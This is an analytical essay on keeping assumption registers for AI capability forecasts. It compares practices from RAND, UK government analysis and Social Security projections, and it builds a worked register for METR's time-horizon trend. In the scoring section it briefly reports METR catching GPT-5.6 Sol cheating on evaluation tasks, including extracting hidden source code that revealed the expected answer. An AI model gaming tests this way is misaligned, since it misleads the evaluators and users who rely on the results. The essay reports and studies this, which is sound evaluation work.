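To find out what might make the Army's assumptions fail, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after a 30-year sleep. They had to work out the Army's new role but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether the United Nations had acquired an effective military force or whether any country had weapons to match America's. The questions showed which changes the experts considered both possible and important, and the team matched them with the list of assumptions. Workshop participants then developed each of four pairs into a detailed future world.

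Planners who end up with too many pairs can rank them by risk, roughly the importance of an assumption multiplied by its probability of failing. This is the same idea as a red-red rating. But Dewar and colleagues advise against cutting the list early. For decades the Army assumed it would keep large forces in Europe, and planners would probably have struck out the disappearance of the Soviet threat as too unlikely, even though the threat did eventually disappear.

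Good signposts are hard to write. A single United Nations intervention would not have proved much about the assumption that America would remain the world's main peacekeeper, and even several in a row might have been ambiguous. Technological signposts are usually clearer, because a weapon has to be demonstrated before anyone can field it. AI measurements have the same advantage, though a forecaster still has to decide in advance how many disappointing results would count as a slowdown.

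A signpost also has to give enough warning. Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning will come before the assumption fails and, if so, whether it will leave time for the action to take effect. If the warning would leave too little time, planners should consider acting now. If no warning will come, they can still wait if the action works quickly after the failure.

Suppose a ministry assumes that AI systems cannot complete software projects that take a person a full year, or 2,000 hours, and that a hedge against being wrong would take two years to put in place. If it chose a measured time horizon of 1,000 hours as its signpost, it would have 3.6 months' warning at 3.6 months per doubling. Two years' warning would require a signpost almost seven doublings earlier, at about 20 hours. The reported level in November 2026 was already about 40 hours, so if the ministry believes that the current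 pace may well continue, it has no reason to wait for a signpost before starting the hedge.

RAND acknowledges that there is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing can prove a planning method's value in the short term, and rely instead on whether planners find it useful. Dewar's book adds some cases. In late 2000, for instance, his team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market turned before the company had fully done so. This is a good example of a hidden assumption, but we don't know how often the method has led to warnings about assumptions that held.

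### Financial statements and Social Security

The standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants distinguish a financial forecast, which presents the results a company expects, from a financial projection, which adds one or more hypothetical assumptions, such as a new factory that the company may not build. Both must include a summary of significant assumptions. US securities law also gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This encourages disclosure, but it also gives lawyers a reason to list as many risks as they can, which makes it harder for readers to find the few that matter.

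The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, face a harder problem because they project its finances 75 years ahead. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* has three complete sets of assumptions about births, deaths, immigration, wages and much else. The intermediate set contains the trustees' best estimates, and the low-cost and high-cost sets give a range. The trustees re-examine all the assumptions every year.

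The projected cost depends heavily on which set of assumptions is used. Under the intermediate assumptions, SSA projects that the cost of retirement and survivors' benefits will peak at 18.65% of taxable payroll in 2086. Under the low-cost assumptions, it generally falls, from 13.54% in 2026 to 12.40%. Income hardly differs among the three sets because the law fixes the payroll tax rate.

The trustees say that actual costs are unlikely to be as extreme as in the low-cost or high-cost set. One reason is that the low-cost set combines several favourable assumptions. If three independent assumptions each had a one in ten chance of turning out that well, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a thousand. A table of low, middle and high cases for AI has the same problem if the high case combines the fastest growth in computing power and spending with the fastest improvement in algorithms.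 The trustees' report therefore also tests assumptions one at a time and, as its contents list shows, compares the three sets with SSA's stochastic projections, in which a computer varies the assumptions at random many times.

The trustees also explain why their projections change. CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, puts the new 75-year shortfall at 4.42% of payroll, up from 3.82% a year earlier. The trustees had cut their long-run fertility assumption from 1.9 to 1.75 children per woman, and lower birth rates account for 0.35 percentage points of the increase. An actuarial note from SSA (2026) divides every annual change since 1983 among six categories of cause. These breakdowns let a reader see which assumptions changed, but they do not make the projections right, since the shortfall is now 2.3 times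 what the trustees projected in 2010.

### Registers without an accounting standard

These practices differ most in what happens when somebody leaves an assumption out.

| Practice | Main purpose | Who can object to a missing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| UK assumptions log | Quality control, and letting others reproduce the analysis | The assurer and the approver, before the work goes out |
| US cost estimate | Audit and budgeting | GAO's auditors and Congress |
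| Assumption-Based Planning | Making a plan more robust | The organisation's own leaders |
| Financial forecast | Informing investors and limiting liability | Accountants, regulators and courts |
| Social Security projection | Public accountability | Congress and anyone who reads the annual report |

An AI forecaster has no comparable approver or auditor, so she can publish a date for some capability without stating any assumptions. A register can still help her, but she has to hold herself to it. The easiest substitute for an approver is an outside reviewer who is named in the register and has no stake in the result. Publishing the register also helps. Dewar suggests presenting such a list as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because readers enjoy pointing out what is missing.

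The trustees' practice of explaining changes would also work well in AI forecasting. When a forecaster moves a date from 2032 to 2029, readers usually can't tell whether AI progressed faster than she expected or whether the date moved for a reason that isn't news about AI, such as METR revising its tasks or her changing her mind about the trend. If she records each change separately and keeps the old values, readers can tell these reasons apart and can also score her original forecast rather than her memory of it.

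AI capability projections can omit much of the paperwork used in these fields. The Government Analysis Function wants effort to be proportionate to the risk and complexity of the work, so a projection in a blog post does not need a steering group. Five entries with numbers, ranges and signposts would be more useful than 50 without them. But a government that intends to spend billions based on an AI projection should check its assumptions as carefully as it would for a submarine programme.

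## What current AI assessments say about their assumptions

Nobody audits AI projections, so the people who write them decide how much to disclose about their assumptions. Five assessments of how AI may develop up to about 2030 show how much this disclosure varies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) devotes a section to capabilities by 2030. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios. The Government Office for Science describes five, and *The future of AI*, written for policymakers by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes another five. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

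The table compares them on six things that a good register would contain.

| Assessment | Premises listed | Kept apart from data | Rated for support | Given a probability | Tied to a signpost | Revisited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Spread through the text | Mostly, by wording such as "if this trend continues" | No | A few, from surveys | Indicators without thresholds | Yes, as a whole |
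| Hobbs and colleagues | Yes, for the trend lines | Yes, in an annex | One called "relatively arbitrary" | No | None in the annex | Cut-off date only |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties and some limitations | Partly | No | No | Left to users | Yes, after three years |
| CFG | Yes, for each scenario | Yes, with evidence on another page | No | No | Measurable definitions only | Cut-off date only |
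| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Yes, five | Yes | In words | No | Refuting conditions without thresholds | Expected, but no date |

None of the five gives a probability for the assumption it depends on most.

### Stated and built-in premises

Google DeepMind's plan has the clearest list of assumptions: today's approach to building AI will continue to dominate, AI will not stop improving at human level, timelines are uncertain, automated research could accelerate progress, and smooth increases in computing power and research effort will not produce sudden large jumps in capability.

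*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers two ways its assumption about today's approach could be false: progress could slow to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous, or a new approach could replace the current one. It argues against a slowdown by claiming that past progress came from more computing power, more data and better algorithms, that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years, and that their growth will keep producing better AI. Some of the evidence is a reason for caution, since the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (twofold) or genome sequencing at its peak (3.3-fold). The paper argues against a replacement by citing the current approach's lead in expertise and investment, the weak incentive to fund alternatives while the current approach keeps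 working, and the lack of a mature rival.

The plan also considers two ways the assumption could fail. If AI progress slowed, the plan would "fail relatively gracefully", because weaker AI would need fewer safeguards. If a new approach replaced the current one, DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider the plan. A register should record these failures separately, because a single impact rating for "the current approach continues" would average a minor problem with a major one.

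The assumption that timelines are uncertain is different, because it is hard to think of an event that would disprove it. It is more like a ground rule that planners should prepare safety measures they could use at any time.

The last two assumptions need to be read together. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an online summary of the plan, says that if AI improves without sudden jumps, developers can test their methods and find mistakes along the way. But the plan only rules out jumps relative to computing power and research effort. If AI systems take over research, that effort could multiply within months, and progress that is smooth per unit of effort would still seem sudden in calendar time. Developers who count on having time to test are therefore also assuming that research effort won't grow too fast.

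CFG starts its scenarios with a section of "baseline assumptions". The Plateau scenario assumes that high-quality data runs out, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. In one of its two endings, a fictional company trains a system that works reliably over long tasks, and two of the baseline assumptions stop holding in mid-2027. A register entry for either of them would therefore need an end date.

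The Government Office for Science states several premises behind its scenarios. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government, which is a ground rule in the auditors' sense. They also generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, though the Office warns that laws, costs or public opposition could prevent this.

Another premise, that AI capabilities will continue to increase, appears among the office's key findings instead. The office scores capability in each scenario from 1 to 5, and even a 1 means AI "substantially more capable" than today's, so none of the five scenarios could have shown anything else. The premise was reasonable in June 2026, but readers should treat it as a starting assumption rather than a result of the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, included a scenario in which progress stops.

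People who reuse an assessment can add their own assumptions. England's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios for health policy and kept only the three with advanced AI, treating high AI capability as a baseline. That makes sense for a department asking how to handle advanced AI, but the department can't use the exercise to identify which of its plans would waste money if progress slowed. A register would record in the entry's history that the department changed high AI capability from "uncertain" to "assumed".

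### The OECD's four trend lines

Annex D of the OECD paper links each scenario to a different extrapolation of METR's time horizon. For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues start from a doubling time of seven months and from GPT-5, which could complete 26-minute tasks 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each of their rules from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to July 2030.

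| Scenario | Assumption about task length | 80% time horizon in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the current length | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 12 hours |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 150 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 40 working years |

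The 40-year figure comes from the arithmetic alone. Hobbs and colleagues write "more than one month" for anything longer than a month, because they think the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that length. At the low end, METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling for stalled progress within weeks of publication.

The rule for accelerating progress has a peculiar consequence. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less, then even infinitely many doublings take only

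$$7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{7}{1-0.9} = 70 \text{ months.}$$

The projected time horizon therefore becomes infinite in mid-2031, whether it starts at 26 minutes or 26 seconds. No real AI system will behave like this, so the rule can at best approximate the first few years.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show how other values would change the result. If each doubling were 30% shorter than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027. If each were 3% shorter, it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037. This is the most useful disclosure in any of the five assessments because it shows in a few sentences that a number nobody has measured can move the result by ten years.

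The dates also imply an assumption about the task length at which this scenario "would come about", which the annex does not state. At a steady seven months per doubling, 2037 is about 20 doublings after GPT-5, but getting from 26 minutes to a month takes fewer than 11. The assumed length must therefore be hundreds of times longer than a month, the limit beyond which the annex treats the measure as unreliable.

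The length of a "month" is also an assumption. Annex D sets it at 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is every hour in a calendar month. METR counts hours of work, and someone working 2,000 hours a year would take more than four months to work 730 hours. At seven months per doubling, using a working month instead of a calendar month shifts a projected date by about 15 months.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) may have the same problem. It states that if the seven-month doubling continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. At that rate, a task length of half an hour in August 2025 would grow to about 95 hours by the start of 2030, which is about four 24-hour days or 12 eight-hour workdays.

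The starting value is also inconsistent. The text of Annex D gives GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success as 217 minutes, while a table two pages later gives 137 minutes for software tasks. METR's figure at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so somebody probably misread "2h17". The error is small, but a register with a single entry for the starting value would have made it harder to print two different values.

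Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate progress on seven kinds of task, including software. The observed doubling times range from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving, so "progress continues" is seven separate assumptions. A reader could accept the one about software and reject the one about driving.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues leave out probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict it. The Government Office for Science argues that scenarios help people prepare for situations where more data would not resolve the uncertainty.

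Listing plausible scenarios without probabilities is reasonable if the aim is to find out where a plan would fail. It is less helpful when a ministry has to decide how much to spend. Suppose that preparing for very rapid progress costs £100 million and would save £1 billion if that progress happened. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, at any probability above 10%. A ministry that has only a list of scenarios still has to judge whether the probability is above 10%, and it may do so without noticing. Without a published probability, nobody can score the assessment later either.

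Bengio and colleagues report some probabilities from other people's surveys. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. In scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, since 18% would be a fall for the specialists. Conditional estimates like this are especially useful in a register because they show how much the probability of one assumption depends on another.

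Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, but say that studies cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. They add that at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power. Over four years, however, twofold annual growth gives a factor of 16, threefold gives 81 and sixfold gives about 1,300, so the published range fits the lower and middle estimates, not the upper one. A reviewer who saw the annual rate, the number of years and the result together would probably have caught this mistake.

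### Where AI 2027 put its assumptions

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, came with research supplements, including a model of when AI systems would become superhuman programmers. Unlike the five assessments, this model included a probability for its most important assumption. It gave 40 to 45% weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last, the rule that the OECD paper later used for accelerating progress.

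A critic on LessWrong reran the code and reported that the results hardly depended on how capable AI already was. This happens because each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The table compares a realistic starting point with an absurd one, assuming that the first doubling takes four months and the target is a time horizon of about 4,000 hours.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Time with steady doublings | Time with shrinking doublings |
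|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 30 | 120 months | 38 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, starting the model with AI about a million times worse than today's delays the result by only a year. The critic argued that any public account of the model should begin with an assumption this influential and show how the results change without it. AI 2027 put it in the supplement, where few readers would look. The critic also suspected double counting, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and the recent acceleration in METR's data could be evidence for either effect but not fully for both.

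One of the model's authors replied that the scenario mentioned the assumption in a section readers could expand, and that he had not tried to hide it. He was open to the criticism that the summary should have highlighted it, and agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short. But he disputed that the results were fixed in advance, because the median dates in the critic's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035. He regarded faster research and an accelerating trend as separate effects. He said a more rigorous model would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions.

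A user called titotal then published a longer critique. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, disagreed with most of the criticisms and announced that a new model was coming.

The critic was right about placement. Lack of time is a good reason for not running more tests, but not for leaving out of the summary that almost half of the model's weight rests on growth that speeds up by itself. However, the model's code and parameters were public, and no outsider could have found the problem without them. None of the five assessments above would allow a comparable test of its main conclusions.

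The OECD's 10% is also in an appendix, but it affects only one of four scenarios. AI 2027's assumption largely determined the date that most people remembered. The more the headline result would change without an assumption, the more prominently a report should state it.

Assumptions also get lost when one document borrows from another. The *International AI Safety Report* reprints the four OECD scenarios with a description, a possible cause and a historical comparison for each, but omits the doubling rules in the OECD's Annex D. Its readers would not learn that the accelerating-progress scenario was linked to a figure the OECD authors considered arbitrary.

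### Signposts and shared evidence

Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring how AI performs on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve and whether new kinds of capability appear. They do not say what level of any of these would change their view. The Government Office for Science asks policymakers to work out for themselves what they would need to measure. A central team could do this once so that every department watches for the same events.

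CFG has done more of the necessary work by building its scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters with measurable definitions. For example, AI counts as automating AI research if it can make the whole process at least three times faster, and powerful open models exist once anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. These definitions could easily become signposts if somebody regularly checked whether they had been met.

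DeepMind's assumption would fail if progress slowed to an "indefinite crawl". This condition is harder to apply because it doesn't specify a period, such as 18 months without a doubling of the time horizon.

The OECD paper contains a better candidate. Hobbs and colleagues report estimates that the computing power used to train models to reason was growing tenfold a year, and that this growth would slow to about fourfold a year once it reached the limit of total available computing power, perhaps in 2026. If tenfold growth continued through 2027, a forecaster would know that something was wrong with this limit.

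The Government Office for Science has the best record of the five at revisiting old assumptions. For the 2026 edition, it reviewed the uncertainties it had chosen in 2023, separated AI's effect on jobs from the extent of AI use, and explained each change. Bengio and colleagues judge that events since January 2025 have been largely consistent with the rapid progress outlined in their previous edition, but a general verdict can hide an assumption that failed. For instance, someone who predicted rapid progress because companies would train ever larger models may have been right about the pace but partly wrong about the reason, since recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training.

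Agreement among these assessments is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the *International AI Safety Report*'s writing team for their input, and that report includes the OECD scenarios. Hobbs also advised on the UK scenarios. All three use METR's data. The OECD paper and DeepMind's plan both rely on one 2024 analysis, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, to show that enough electricity, chips and data will be available until 2030. An error in its electricity estimates would therefore affect both. Registers with a column for the source of each assumption would make such overlaps obvious.

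### A register in the drafting cycle

The *International AI Safety Report* goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The international panel, senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then comment on a combined draft. A register would be most useful if the writers started it before the first round. Whenever they wrote "if this trend continues", they would add an entry with the trend, its source and the conclusions that depend on it. An electricity grid specialist could then review the assumptions about power without reading the whole chapter, while there was still time to change the analysis.

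By the second round, the register would mostly help reviewers check that the summary mentions the assumptions with the greatest effect. Government nominees might try to remove an entry they found embarrassing, such as one about export controls on chips. The writers could refuse but should still record the objection.

After publication, the owners would keep their entries up to date, and the next edition could begin with the entries that had changed. At least one organisation, appliedAI, has planned for this kind of work. Its *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which makes projections for the next 36 months, has a chapter on update triggers, review intervals and version control.

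A new series of assessments could include a register from the start. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies. That should make it easier for them to publish assumptions that a government or company would dislike.

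Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models commit to estimating when they will build one that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. The result is close to an entry in an assumption register, but companies do not have to publish the full document that contains it, so outsiders may never see it.

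The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a related practice called traceable accounts. For each key finding, the IPCC explains how it judged the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the level of agreement among experts. It summarises these judgements as a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the evidence allows, it also gives a likelihood in standard terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

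A traceable account sets out the evidence for a conclusion, while a register lists every conclusion that depends on a given assumption and is updated between editions. For the claim that AI will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030, a traceable account would explain how good METR's measurements are and whether experts trust them. The register would have an entry for the assumption that task length will keep doubling every seven months, with a probability, a signpost and an owner. If the doubling time changed, the owner could look up which other passages in the assessment needed correcting.

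## A worked register for one capability projection

This section builds a register for the claim that the 50% time horizon on software tasks keeps doubling at its recent rate until the end of 2030. To make the claim falsifiable, "recent rate" is defined here as an average doubling time of 3 to 4.5 months, counted from METR's November 2026 update. This gives a time horizon of between 40 and 1,800 working years at the end of 2030, rather than a single figure of 270, because small differences in doubling time compound over four years.

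### Finding premises by negation

A forecaster who asks herself what she is assuming will mostly list assumptions she has already considered. A more specific task is to write down the opposite of her claim and ask, as in a premortem, what could have caused it. The negation of each answer is an assumption behind the original claim.

The claim can fail in three ways. Growth could be slower than the range allows, faster than it allows, or METR could become unable to measure it. This list is complete at this level, although the more detailed levels below it can leave out a lot.

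If growth was slower than projected, companies may have run short of chips, researchers may have run out of good ideas, AI systems may have been little help with research, or a government may have halted development. The fast pace of 2026 may also have been a burst that was already ending. Each of these possible explanations gives a premise for the register.

Suppose instead that growth was faster because AI systems took over most of the research. People who defend a claim about continued progress easily miss this case, since faster progress doesn't feel like being wrong. But the error would be serious for a ministry that prepared for 2030 and needed to be ready in 2028.

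The third case leads to premises about measurement. METR may run out of hard tasks, have to guess how long tasks take humans, or be unable to tell honest successes from cheating.

By negating a claim, a forecaster finds only the premises of the claim as worded. METR's time horizon could double on schedule while AI stayed unreliable at ordinary software work, so negating the projection doesn't reveal the premise that test results carry over to real work. To find that premise, the forecaster has to negate the conclusion a reader wants to draw, such as "AI will be running my company's software projects by 2029."

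### The register

The ratings use the red, amber and green definitions from the UK template. The signposts and review dates are suggestions.

| Entry | Assumption | Type | Quality | Impact | Signpost of failure | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | METR's tasks stay a fair sample of software work as it adds longer ones | Measurement | Red | Red | Fewer than ten tasks longer than the leading model's horizon | When METR changes its tasks, or June 2027 |
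| Human time | The time a person needs stays a fair measure of difficulty, even for tasks of many years | Conceptual | Red | Red | METR has timed people on fewer than a quarter of the tasks above 40 hours | June 2027 |
| Scoring | METR can tell real successes from cheating | Measurement | Amber | Red | Horizon more than doubles if cheating counts as success | Each new leading model |
| Carry-over | Success on tests carries over to ordinary work | Empirical | Red | Green for the claim, red for most uses of it | Horizons inside companies grow at less than half METR's pace for a year | March 2027 |
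| Pace | The recent pace, not the long-run pace, applies until 2030 | Empirical | Amber | Red | Horizon below 460 hours at the end of March 2028 | June 2027 |
| Computing power | It keeps growing at about the recent rate | Empirical | Amber | Red | Largest training run of 2028 less than eight times that of 2026 | December 2027 |
| Algorithms | They keep improving at about the recent rate | Empirical | Amber | Red | Efficiency gain below twofold in a year | December 2027 |
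| AI research | AI help with research neither stalls nor sharply speeds progress | Empirical | Red | Red | Doubling time below 2.5 or above 5 months over a year | March 2027 |
| Shocks | No law, war or shortage interrupts development for long | Empirical | Red | Red | A leading developer stops training large models for six months | Any new licensing law or export control, or June 2027 |
| Everything else | No unlisted cause takes growth outside the range | Empirical | Red | Red | Growth leaves the range and no other entry explains it | June 2027 |

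Nine of the ten impact ratings are red, so they don't help in deciding which entry to work on first. They are red because the claim depends on four years of exponential growth, which turns almost any error into a large one. For the easier claim that AI will complete 2,000-hour tasks by the end of 2030, the impact of Pace would be green, since the long-run rate is enough, and Shocks would be less serious too. A one-year halt would cut the 2030 figure tenfold, but that still leaves about 26 working years. A forecaster may therefore decide to publish the easier claim.

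### Evidence on measurement

In March, METR (2026) ranked the choice of tasks first among the sources of uncertainty in its results. Its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a different selection could often have doubled or halved a model's horizon. When METR left out its public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. The Decoder counted only five tasks of 16 hours or more in the suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

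Faisal reports that the human times for the longer tasks added in November are mostly estimates. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues ends by acknowledging that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Every model attempts the same tasks, so for the models METR has already measured, an unlucky selection probably distorts the level of the trend more than its pace. But the claim depends on tasks that METR has not yet written.

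The human times are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

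At the current pace, a correction of 30% down or 47% up equals only about two months of progress. An error that grows with task length would matter more. If METR measured the length of today's tasks correctly but overestimated that of the longest tasks of 2030 tenfold, the true doubling time would be almost five months instead of the measured 3.6, and the claim would be false.

The register classes human time as a conceptual assumption because measuring it more accurately would not settle the main problem. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Teams complete software projects of 270 working years by dividing the work, so it is unclear how many single tasks of that length exist for an AI system to succeed at. The best answer to this doubt is METR's own example of debugging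 a complex system. Each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones, and the chain of problems could be very long.

The register includes scoring because of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

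| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. METR did not consider any of the three robust. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible, because a user who wants working software gains nothing from a model that finds the answer key. But a dissenter could argue that the rule understates ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. By the register's signpost, this assumption had already failed for one model. Its quality is not rated red only because METR applies a consistent rule and has people check suspicious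 runs.

### Evidence on ordinary work and on the pace

Most of the evidence on Carry-over is unfavourable. Hong (2026), of Epoch AI, reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models were tried on real tasks from Epoch's work and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its staff assign than on the tasks in METR's original suite.

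Some evidence points the other way. On METR's task of designing new AI evaluations, the best models went in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. Ability at this kind of work may therefore be rising too, from a lower level. If so, performance on ordinary work would lag behind the benchmark, and a planner would need to know by how long.

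Pace concerns how long the current speed will last. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The doubling time reported in November 2026 is about 110 days. Because each doubling time is shorter than the last, a dissenter might expect either further acceleration or a return to normal after an unusual burst.

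Some of the speed-up also comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, the change in tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole record stayed at 196 days.

A signpost for Pace has to be set for a date when the competing trend lines are far enough apart to distinguish. If a single measurement can be off by a factor of two either way, the lines need to differ by a factor of four. With doubling times of 110 and 196 days, that takes about 16 months, until the end of March 2028. The faster line will then be at about 920 hours and the slower one at about 230, with the register's threshold of 460 hours one doubling from each. Several models measured on the same tasks could give an earlier hint, because they share some of the same errors. But one disappointing model in spring 2027 would not be enough evidence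 that the trend has broken.

### Evidence on the causes of progress

Critics of the Computing power assumption usually argue that shortages of electricity, chips or money will end fourfold annual growth before 2030. A pessimist about the Algorithms assumption would add that testing new algorithms takes computing power, so both could slow together.

The evidence for the entry on AI research is the most important in the register and the least public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information from the company. Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its conclusions. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It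 concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The quality rating is therefore red, even though METR is a careful evaluator and had unusually good access.

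Shocks have already happened on a small scale. When METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the US government was blocking Anthropic's newly released Mythos 5, as The Decoder reported. The fast trend was still intact in November, so one blocked model evidently did not stop progress. A longer interruption could stop it, and even if the chance of a serious interruption is 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for four years is about 66%. A dissenter could argue that a shock might also speed progress up, for example if two governments started racing each other.

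### Recording dissent

A red rating can mean that everyone agrees the evidence is poor, or that informed people disagree about what it shows. These situations call for different responses, so a register should record disagreement separately. The 2002 joint estimate on Iraq did this by including a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which correctly saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Readers who looked for the dissent could find it, but it did not change the main conclusion.

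A useful record of dissent includes the dissenter's name, the objection in words the dissenter accepts, the dissenter's own estimate, and a result that would count against the dissenter's view. For Carry-over, Naam is the obvious choice. He estimates that at 80% success, AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Both figures are far below what METR's chart implies, and he says the gap is growing. If the gap shrank over the next year, that would count against his view. The entry's owner can record all of this without agreeing with Naam.

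Averaging the dissenters' views would be a mistake. On AI research, Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. A compromise between them would be that AI help keeps progress at about its present pace. That is the register's assumption, but neither of them holds it, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt it.

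### A register for the opposite claim

Most of the doubts in the first register count against fast progress, so someone who reads only that register may expect a slowdown. That expectation also rests on assumptions. Suppose a rival forecaster claims that progress will slow sharply before 2030, meaning that the doubling time rises above 12 months and stays there for at least a year. Negating her claim gives the following list.

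| Assumption | Type | Evidence and dissent | Quality | Impact | Signpost of failure | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input becomes scarce before 2030 | Empirical | A 2024 analysis found enough chips, data and electricity until 2030; dissenters expect investors to pull out first | Red | Red | Training runs still growing fourfold a year in 2028 | December 2027 |
| The recent speed-up came from a source that will run out | Empirical | Rapid growth in reinforcement learning is a plausible one, but no slowdown has appeared | Amber | Red | Doubling time still below 4.5 months at the end of 2027 | June 2027 |
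| AI help with research does not make up for the shortage | Empirical | METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic; Naam is sceptical | Red | Red | Faster progress with no increase in computing power | March 2027 |
| The slowdown is real and not a limit of the tests | Measurement | METR's suite has already run short of hard tasks once | Amber | Red | Progress slows on METR's tasks but not on other measures | When METR changes its tasks |
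| Everything else | Empirical | Unknown | Red | Red | No slowdown, although every other entry held | June 2027 |

This claim is no better supported than the first one. Anyone making it also has to explain why a shortage would arrive before 2030 when the trend has not yet changed.

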